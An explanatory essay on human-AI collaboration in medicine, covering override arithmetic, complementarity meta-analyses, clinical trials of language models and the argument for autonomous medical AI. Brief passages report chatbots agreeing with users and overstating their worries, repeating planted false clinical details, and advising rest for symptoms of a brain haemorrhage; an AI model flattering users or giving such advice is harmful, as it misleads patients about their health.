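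### What the patient should believe about her shadow

Given the system's verdict, the odds that her shadow is a scar rather than a tumour are 9 to 1. Suppose that, among people with shadows like hers, an earlier kidney cancer is three times as common in those with a tumour as in those with a scar. If the earlier cancer doesn't affect how the system classifies either kind of shadow, her history divides the odds by three, to 3 to 1, which makes the probability of a scar 75%.

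The specialist's opinion counts too. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, both when the shadow is a tumour and when it is a scar. Suppose also that her mistakes are independent of the system's, and that she didn't know about the kidney either. Her verdict of a tumour then divides the odds of a scar by four.

| What the patient takes into account | Odds of a scar | Probability of a scar |
|---|---|---|
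| The system's verdict alone | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The verdict and her old cancer | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The verdict and the specialist's opinion | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| All three | 3 to 4 | 43% |

The old cancer and the specialist's opinion together make a tumour more likely than a scar, though neither does alone. If she relied only on the system's verdict, she would stay 90% confident that it is a scar. Even the old cancer alone could change what she should do, because it raises the chance of a tumour from 10% to 25%. That might justify a biopsy, although the system's conclusion would still probably be right.

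Her own information matters less when the system is more reliable. If the verdict had made a scar 99% likely, the old cancer would have reduced that probability only to 97%.

The patient must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the system had received her full medical history, and its record of nine correct verdicts in ten came from patients with histories like hers, considering that history again would not change the 90%. Jäger doubts that double counting is a serious problem for people who weigh their own reasons, because the fact that an authority relied on a reason is different from the reason itself. But the two facts overlap, so the patient can't multiply the odds as if they were independent.

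### How she could know that the fact matters

The calculation gave the patient a number that she cannot work out herself. She knows she had kidney cancer, which in Goldman's terms is an exoteric fact. But she would need esoteric knowledge to say how much more common such a history is among people with tumours, or whether the system classifies her kind of shadow as accurately as other kinds. If tumours that spread from the kidney look more like scars than other tumours do, the system's conclusion deserves less weight than its overall record suggests, and 75% is too high.

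The weak point of the total evidence view for non-experts is that they could easily mistake an irrelevant fact for an important one. Lange's fourth condition requires the patient to recognise a reason that the system missed, but she might think that the shadow must be a scar because she feels well, or a tumour because her chest aches when it rains. If she made a large adjustment for every such fact, she could end up less accurate than someone who always adopted the system's conclusion.

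If she lowers her probability from 90% to 75% and the old cancer is irrelevant, she can expect a Brier score 0.0225 worse than if she had left it alone. Ignoring the cancer if it is relevant would worsen her expected score by the same amount. So if she had to choose between these two figures, she should choose 75% only if the cancer is more likely than not to be relevant. But mentioning it to somebody who can judge its relevance takes almost no effort, so she should do that even if it probably doesn't matter.

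Lange suggests giving the missing information to the AI and asking for an updated assessment. The hospital's system can't use this information if it accepts only scans. A chatbot can, but if it tends to agree with its users, it may overstate whatever worries her. She could reduce this risk by first asking which facts about a patient would change the interpretation of such a shadow, without saying which apply to her. Hospital questionnaires work similarly, because someone with medical knowledge has already decided what to ask.

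The patient would then contribute the fact and defer to a more knowledgeable source on how much it should count, so she would be weighing evidence only in the sense of making sure nothing relevant is left out. A radiologist can better judge the strength of the evidence herself, but it takes experiments to show whether radiologists improve on the system when they overrule it. If the hospital gave a well-tested system the patient's whole history along with her scan, she would have little to add, so adopting its conclusion and weighing it would usually lead her to the same belief.

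## When an expert working with AI does better than AI alone

A hospital that keeps its radiologists after buying an AI system usually expects them to catch the system's mistakes. To do that, they have to reject some of its verdicts, and some of those rejections will be wrong. So even a very good radiologist who reviews the system's work can make the final readings better or worse.

### Helping the expert and improving on the AI

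Complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it by error on a set of cases, where the pair's error must be lower than both the person's and the AI's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this strong synergy, and uses "weak synergy" for a pair that beats only one of the two.

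News reports that "AI helps doctors" are usually about weak synergy. Suppose a specialist reads 80 out of 100 scans correctly alone and 86 with the system's help, while the system alone reads 90 correctly. The system helped her, but the hospital would have had more correct readings without her. If the law requires a doctor to make the final decision, the relevant comparison is between 80 and 86. Otherwise, the hospital should also compare her 86 with the system's 90.

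Ferrario and colleagues point out that even two poor judges can achieve strong synergy, by doing slightly better together than either does alone. A pair can also do better on average while doing worse for some group of patients, or gain very little for a lot of extra work. Nobody can calculate complementarity until the right answers are known, so a radiologist can't use it to decide whether to trust the system about the scan in front of her.

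### When overriding pays

A person overrides the AI by rejecting its answer and using another. When a question has only two possible answers, such as tumour or scar, every override either corrects an error or introduces one.

Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, and the expert overrides a share *r* of its errors and a share *w* of its correct answers. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the expert left it alone, which has probability *p*(1 − *w*), or if the AI was wrong and she overrode it, which has probability (1 − *p*)*r*. Adding these gives the pair's accuracy:

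*p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *pw*

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. An expert who overrides half of its mistakes and a tenth of its correct answers fixes 50 readings and spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. If she fixes the same 50 mistakes but overrides only 3% of the correct answers, she spoils 27, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92.3%.

The expert improves on the AI only if (1 − *p*)*r* > *pw*, or equivalently, *r*/*w* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

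| AI's accuracy | Mistakes in 1,000 cases | How many times likelier she must be to override a mistake than a correct answer | Most correct answers she can override and break even, if she catches half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 75% | 250 | 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 0.5% |

The more accurate an AI is, therefore, the harder it is for an expert to improve on it, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers that the expert could wrongly override. If a system is right 99% of the time, an expert who corrected every mistake would not improve accuracy if she also overrode one in 99 of the correct answers. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch, since a better system has probably stopped making the obvious ones.

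An expert who overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it is only as accurate as she would be alone, because the final answer is always hers. To improve on a system that is more accurate than she is, she has to override it selectively. Suppose the system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the specialist is right 80% of the time whether or not the system is. She overrides it only when she feels sure. If she feels sure in half the cases where she is right and in one in 20 where she is wrong, she corrects 40 of the system's 100 mistakes and spoils 9 of its 900 correct answers. Together they are right 93.1% of the time, compared with 90% for the system alone. This gain depends entirely on her confidence being a good guide to whether she is right. It also helps if she knows something the system doesn't, such as that the patient once had kidney cancer.

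The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some are worse than others. Suppose the system is right in 90% of the cases it calls a scar, and missing a tumour is three times as bad as a false alarm. An expert who reviews only those cases then does more good than harm if she is more than three times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one. If both mistakes were equally bad, she would have to be more than nine times as likely.

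Hospitals could measure *r* and *w* by recording the system's answer, the radiologist's decision and the eventual diagnosis. This takes a long time if the system is very accurate. A system that is right 99% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 scans. If the radiologist caught five of them, the true rate at which she catches mistakes could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%.

### Too much trust and too little

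Experts misjudge when to override an AI in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. It lowers *r* because the expert lets mistakes through. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. It raises *w* because the expert rejects correct answers.

An expert can accept an AI system's mistakes or override its correct answers, and the obvious way to reduce one error tends to increase the other. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and an expert overrides 20% of its mistakes and 3% of its correct answers. Per 1,000 cases, she fixes 20 answers and spoils 27, a net loss of seven. If a warning about automation bias makes her override both twice as often, she fixes 40 and spoils 54, and the net loss doubles to 14. If she instead overrode both less often, the net loss would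 shrink, but she would never do better than the system alone. To do that, she needs a better way of telling its mistakes from its correct answers.

*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combined six studies of more than 300 medical professionals, who looked at heart traces, knee scans, spinal X-rays and videos of the gut. The professionals recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI that was usually about 80% accurate, and then decided again. When the advice contradicted them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

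This may not have been aversion to algorithms in particular, because people also give too little weight to advice from other people. Cabitza and colleagues call sticking to one's first answer self-anchoring bias, and their procedure may have encouraged it by making everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Advice still raised accuracy by a few percentage points. It helped even in two studies where the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so the doctors in those studies must have been fairly good at choosing which advice to take.

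### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They compared the results using 370 effect sizes, each the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, which allows comparison across different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

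The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at telling real hotel reviews from fake ones and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. People alone classified 81% of the birds correctly, and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. The override formula supports this. The AI's equal accuracy left the same room for improvement in both tasks, and to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes about birds.

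The type of task made a significant difference, but showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation did not, overall. Working together produced losses when the task was to choose among fixed options and a gain of 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could have been due to chance. In over 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the work to people and AI in advance.

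In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these results are too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and never revealed the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues drew on included conditions with such feedback.

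Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated a loss of 0.17 without feedback and a gain of 0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the estimates were further apart, at a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. This makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations to distrust unless they find out which answers were wrong.

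The evidence for this is still thin. The estimated gain with both feedback and explanations comes from 24 effect sizes, and its margin of error includes zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those experiments might explain the difference. In three studies with more detailed data, people who had informative signals learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. That reduces the loss from pairing them with the AI, but someone who always follows the AI will only match it. Radiologists also get worse feedback than participants in an experiment, because biopsy results come late and rarely cover the scans they dismiss.

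Peng Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), with similar results. According to the abstract, which Fitton (2025) reproduces, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the AI's output along with the case than when they had to judge the case themselves first.

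There is less evidence about language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten studies that met its criteria. Two measured diagnostic accuracy, and their combined result was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. In two others, clinicians with a model scored about five percentage points higher on diagnosis and management, but the result in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the result.

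### Doctors and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

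Many of the doctors probably never saw an answer as good as the ones that scored 92%, though some may have seen one and rejected it. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors had to write their own, and 29 of the 50 had used such a model less than once a month or never. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not test why the doctors failed to benefit. If poor prompts were the reason, training or a built-in prompt might help a lot.

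GPT-4 also did not work entirely alone, because doctors had examined the patients and written the summaries it received. It answered only six cases, three times each, so its lead over doctors without it is uncertain. Goh and colleagues estimated the lead at 16 points, with a plausible range from 2 to 30. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which reports a similar trial with 92 doctors, provides good evidence of weak synergy, because doctors with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it on questions about how to manage a patient's care.

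*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combines the reasoning of several language models to detect and manage rare diseases. In a test on past cases, 23 doctors first assessed each case by themselves, then saw the system's assessment and could revise their own. Success with a patient meant being right at every stage, from first suspecting a rare disease to predicting its course. The system succeeded with 21.3% of rare-disease patients, doctors with its help with 10.0%, and doctors alone with 0.8%. Poor prompts cannot explain why doctors with the system's help did worse than the system alone, because they received its output without having to ask for it.

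Much of the gap arose at the first stage. Doctors alone suspected a rare disease in 37% of the patients who had one, compared with 57% for doctors using the system and 78% for the system alone. Seeing the system's output led doctors to correct about half of their mistakes at this stage and to change only 7% of their correct answers to wrong ones. These last two figures measure how the AI changed the doctors' answers, whereas *r* and *w* measure how the doctors changed the AI's. The AI helped the doctors a great deal, but they may still have made its answers worse.

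*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to work out the override rates. Its system, PULSE, made the right diagnosis in 47 of 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases, saw PULSE's output and then diagnosed them again. In their final diagnoses, each was wrong on 4 to 10 of the 47 cases PULSE had got right, so *w* was between 9% and 21%. Each was right on at most 3 of the 35 cases PULSE had got wrong, so *r* was at most 9%. (There were many possible diagnoses, so *r* here counts only the mistakes that a doctor replaced with the right answer.) To improve on PULSE, a specialist would have needed an *r* more than 1.3 times as high as *w*, and none did.

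| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Reasoning about diagnoses (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Rare diseases, all stages right (Chen and colleagues) | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% |
| Hormone-related cases, junior specialists who answered first (Huang and colleagues) | 35% | 57% | 48% to 56% |

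Six other doctors in Huang's study saw PULSE's output from the start. Their results varied more, and at least one, a doctor still in training, reached 62%, four cases more than PULSE alone. This fits Liu's finding that clinicians gain more from seeing the AI's output along with the case. But four cases is a small lead, and with six doctors, one might have achieved it by luck. A senior specialist was right in 66% of cases without help. It would have been more interesting to see how the specialist did with PULSE, since people who are better than the AI are the ones who usually gain from working with it.

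### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this procedure or one in which an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups got a correct all-clear. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

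The procedure probably worked well partly because it didn't rely on radiologists to check every conclusion the AI reached. The AI selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and the radiologists spent their time on reading. This is closer to the division of labour that Vaccaro and colleagues found in only three experiments. But the trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it shows that radiologists do better with AI than without it, but not that they do better than AI alone.

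Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did include AI alone. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many as the two radiologists, or about 245. So the radiologist and AI found roughly 16 cancers that AI alone would have missed. This is encouraging, but it counts only cancers found. Adding a second reader who can flag mammograms that the first one passed can't reduce the number of cancers found, however many false alarms she adds.

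Such gains are possible only if radiologists and AI miss different cancers. A Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, suggests they do. It covered 249,402 screenings and 2,033 cancers, with the AI set to be as sensitive as the radiologists who read each mammogram first.

| | Found by first radiologist | Found by AI |
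|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening had detected | 1,252 | 1,166 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, between screenings | 39 | 126 |
| Total | 1,291 | 1,292 |

The totals are almost the same, but the radiologists and the AI each found at least 86 cancers that the other missed. Together they found at least 1,378, or 68% of all the cancers, compared with 64% for either alone. The results differ between the rows partly because the study counted a cancer as detected at screening only if radiologists had called it abnormal at the time, which favors them in the first row and the AI in the second. The study still shows that a hospital can find more cancers by using both, as long as it can handle the extra false alarms.

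### Combining answers instead of overriding them

An expert can also contribute without reviewing the AI's answer. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used diagnoses that doctors and five AI models had given for more than 2,100 written case descriptions to simulate groups of doctors, groups of models, and mixed groups. The groups of models outperformed 85% of the doctors on average, but the mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. When the models failed, a doctor often knew the right diagnosis. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, explains the results in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

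The benefit was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers, because two sources that are both wrong will rarely give the same answer. Suppose three sources are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On a question with two possible answers, their majority is right 65% of the time. If there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, any diagnosis that two of them share is almost certainly right. Choosing the shared diagnosis when there is one, and picking one of the three at random when they all differ, makes the group right about 74% of the time.

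Three AI models would usually gain less than this, because models tend to share mistakes even when there are many options. A doctor's mistakes are more likely to be different, so her opinion is valuable even if she is less accurate than every model, provided she gives it before seeing theirs. The group also avoids automation bias and algorithm aversion, because a fixed rule combines the answers and nobody has to decide when to override another member.

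The doctors in the simulation diagnosed written cases, not real patients. A hospital would also have to pay several doctors to diagnose the same patient. As the models improve, a good rule should give the doctors' votes less weight. If one source is right 99% of the time, two sources that are each right 60% of the time should outvote it only in rare circumstances, such as when they independently name the same unusual disease.

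### How people lost their place in chess teams

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer during the game. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which positions to examine more closely and which program to believe when the programs disagreed. For some years people cited this as proof that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone.

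Chess programs then became so strong that people found it very hard to improve on their moves. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and use any program they like, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. This doesn't prove that the players contribute nothing, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway, which leaves little for anyone to add. But someone who replaces a program's move with one that looks better to her is now far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one, as the formula predicts when *p* is close to 1.

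It is especially hard for a human partner to stay useful in chess, because the program already has all the information about the position. A doctor can add information by examining the patient, noticing that he is short of breath, and asking about an operation abroad that nobody recorded. Doctors may therefore remain useful for longer than chess players, but more because they can gather information than because they are better at interpreting it.

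## The argument for replacing human experts

Chess programs choose better moves than grandmasters, but grandmasters still earn a living because people like to watch other people play. A machine can therefore take over a task without putting anyone out of work. If a hospital let an AI system read chest scans with no radiologist reviewing them, it would have replaced people at one task. Radiologists could still explain results and help plan treatment. The hospital would replace a person if it then needed only nine radiologists instead of ten. The profession would disappear only if so little work remained that nobody trained for it.

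Even if AI becomes more accurate than human experts, it need not replace them. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. Hospitals still employ radiologists. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* points to reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as laws against replacing radiologists and the risk of lawsuits. AI may also create work. The physician Dhruv Khullar, cited in the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, asks whether AI will reduce the number of health workers, since a system that detects more abnormalities leads to more follow-up.

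### Formulas against clinicians

The dispute over replacing experts began with simple formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same things, such as which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. In one of the studies, for example, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their files, but a formula that used only school records and an aptitude test score was at least as accurate. William Grove and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2000 with 136 studies. Formulas did clearly better in nearly half of them, and clinicians in only eight.

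Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. (The patient's old kidney cancer is a fact of this kind.)

Clinicians were still needed after these results. Meehl distinguished between collecting information and combining it, and the formulas only combined it, so somebody still had to interview the prisoner or examine the patient. Later tests of medical computers have a similar limitation. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed judging such systems on difficult written cases, and researchers have done so ever since. But in a written case, a doctor has already collected the facts and decided which are worth mentioning.

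### The case for AI alone

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. They claim that AI is now good at collecting information as well as combining it. Their argument needs four premises:

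1. AI alone matches or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Once AI alone is consistently better at a task, a physician who reviews its work makes the results worse.
3. What researchers have found in simulations also holds for real patients.
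4. Nothing else that physicians contribute is worth more than the accuracy lost by keeping them involved.

If all four are true, patients would get the best care from AI alone, at least for these tasks. The article predicts that AI will be ready to work on its own in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. It leaves surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures to people, so it argues for replacing doctors only at certain tasks. Vinod Khosla went further in a post on X, quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*: "Game mostly over for human doctors vs. AI?"

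Three of the four authors stand to gain if health systems accept the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care with AI. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Emanuel is a partner at a firm that invests in healthcare. The Medical Republic also complains that JAMA's press release called the opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study". Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. This is a poor defence of the practice. A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but it does give readers a reason to check which studies the authors chose. The American Medical Association (AMA), their most prominent opponent, represents doctors, whose incomes are also at stake.

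Vaccaro's and Liu's analyses give good support to the claim about human review where doctors overrule a better system case by case. The claim isn't evidence against other ways of combining doctors and AI, such as the Swedish screening procedure in which AI determined how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The other three premises need separate evidence.

### Whether AI beats physicians at these tasks

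The broadest comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's o1 models against hundreds of physicians in six experiments. On 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. On five cases about managing a patient's care, the model scored 89%, while physicians with ordinary reference works scored 34%.

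The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians listed possible diagnoses at three stages, using only what staff had written down by then. Two other physicians judged the lists and usually could not tell which came from AI.

| Stage | AI right or very close | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
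| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor saw the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead over the better physician was nine patients on arrival but only two by admission, so its advantage was largest when there was little information. In a separate experiment, it was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss. According to comments in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong, so its mistakes might be concentrated among, say, the elderly or people who don't speak English.

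The gap on the management cases may also exaggerate how much better the model is than the physicians. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the model's ability can't explain the whole gap. If graders give points for each sensible step, a model that lists every step it can think of has an advantage over a busy doctor who writes down only the important ones.

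Two studies published together in Nature in 2026 tested systems that do more than read a finished case. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) presents MIRA, which works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions the patient, orders tests, interprets the results and writes a treatment plan. Its creators tested it on 574 real emergency cases covering eight diagnoses, with a second AI playing the patient. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA and physicians worked through 311 of these cases under the same conditions. MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8% of them, four specialists in 78.1%, and a mixed group of specialists and junior doctors in 71.1%.

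The comparison has some flaws. The simulated patient's answers came from hospital records and may have been tidier than what frightened people say in an emergency department. The physicians worked in Germany, while the cases were American. The case collection is available to researchers, so the models may have been trained on parts of it.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), published in Nature in 2026, compared Google's AMIE, an AI system that manages patients over several visits, with 21 primary care doctors. Trained actors played 100 patients in text chats. Each actor went through the same three visits twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. Specialists rated the overall plan as appropriate after 95% of first visits with AMIE and 72% of those with doctors. The doctors were not used to treating people by text chat, which probably held them back.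 Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted by The Decoder, thought that many of AMIE's advantages were in how precise and complete its plans were, and saw fewer clear differences in whether they were correct.

Other comparisons in the JAMA article are less fair to physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a Microsoft system that reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The JAMA article also acknowledges a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including some on cases with unusual features.

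The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cites a test of 31 language models on real requests for specialist advice. Some models gave recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and most of the models would be a poor choice for a hospital today. Scores on general medical tests only moderately predicted a model's safety, so a buyer could not have used them to identify the safest one.

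Still, AI's lead over physicians on written information seems well supported. Rival companies and universities have found it in experiments, often with raters who did not know whose answers they were judging. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies with stronger ones, so the physicians would probably be further behind now.

### Who collects the facts

A reader commenting on Prasad's essay raises the best objection to relying on these results. A person has usually assembled, checked and corrected the written cases on which AI outperforms doctors. Real records contain diagnoses pasted in ten years ago and never corrected. The reader mentions a live record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

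If this is right, it also weakens the evidence that doctors make AI worse. A study in which all the facts of the case are true gives doctors no chance to catch a false one. The comment cites an experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in the clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers.

MIRA partly meets this objection because it has to choose what to ask and which tests to order. But its simulated patient could only repeat what a doctor had already written down. Getting the facts from a patient who doesn't know which ones matter would be a harder test.

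In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read a description of symptoms, imagined having them at home, and decided what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models. The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

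When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models' answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models identified one less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse at this than people without the models, and no better at deciding what to do. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a model in similar words. One received the correct advice to get emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

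Emanuel and Baker-Butler reject this study in a reply that their critic Robert Wachter published on his blog as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They argue that it tested go-betweens rather than patients. A participant who reads that someone has the worst headache of his life might tell the AI about a "bad headache", but a person who had that headache would describe it properly. In their view, the study shows only that laypeople should not stand between patients and AI.

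Participants' omissions explain at most part of the failure. They may well account for the drop in how often the models mentioned a relevant condition, from 95% to about 69% in conversation with participants. But the participants gave a relevant condition in less than 35% of their answers, so many of them had seen a good suggestion and not used it. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right. An AI system that acted on its own diagnosis would partly avoid this problem, because the patient wouldn't have to pick the right suggestion, but it would still have to persuade her to go to hospital.

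The objection about go-betweens also applies to some of the evidence that Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer. They cite an earlier AMIE study in which specialists approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians. The patients in that study were actors, who were also describing someone else's symptoms. Trained actors who have studied a script are probably easier to question than Bean's participants or real patients.

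### Real visits and real outcomes

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), which studied 461 visits by real patients to an online urgent care clinic in Los Angeles. The patients had problems such as coughs and urinary infections. An AI system questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's advice then saw the patient and made the final decision. According to epocrates, expert reviewers rated the AI's advice as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. The AI's advice was rated better in about 96 visits, the physician's in about 52, and the two were rated equal in the rest.

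So AI can question real patients about common complaints and give good advice, which fairly answers the suspicion that it succeeds only with tidy written cases. The study is much weaker evidence that physicians make AI's advice worse. Caroline Goldzweig, one of its senior authors, says in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care* that nobody knows whether the physicians scrolled down far enough to see the advice. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* adds that the study included only visits in which the AI was confident, and that the reviewers knew which advice came from AI. HCPLive (2025) also notes that two of the researchers have ties to K Health.

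Even with perfect reviewers, the study would have measured the quality of the advice, not what happened to the patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, thinks the JAMA argument leaves out this difference. People who try to improve hospitals have learned over decades that improving a process, such as choosing the right test, often does little to improve outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. For example, a system that finds more small tumours does not help patients if those tumours would never have harmed them.

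Ranji's example is a 2026 randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which a language model advised clinicians. The advice improved the diagnoses and treatment plans they recorded, but it did not significantly reduce the rate of treatment failure. The trial didn't test AI alone, and the lack of a significant reduction doesn't rule out a small benefit. Many primary care patients would also get better whatever their diagnosis. Still, better diagnoses are valuable mainly because they lead to better health, and in this trial they did not clearly do so.

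At least one small trial of AI with real patients measured something closer to health. In 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while people who had usual care from doctors took more than 56. Each group had only about 16 patients, and the task was narrow, but it was one of the five that the JAMA article discusses.

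Emanuel accepts that there are too few studies in ordinary clinics. In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), he blames this on the lack of rules about liability, payment and approval. Hospitals could do some of the research now by running an AI system on their own patients' records, hiding its conclusions from the doctors, and later comparing its diagnoses and theirs with what turned out to be wrong with each patient. This would show whether the AI or the doctors make better diagnoses from real records, without putting anyone at risk. But finding out whether patients live longer with AI alone would require treating some of them that way.

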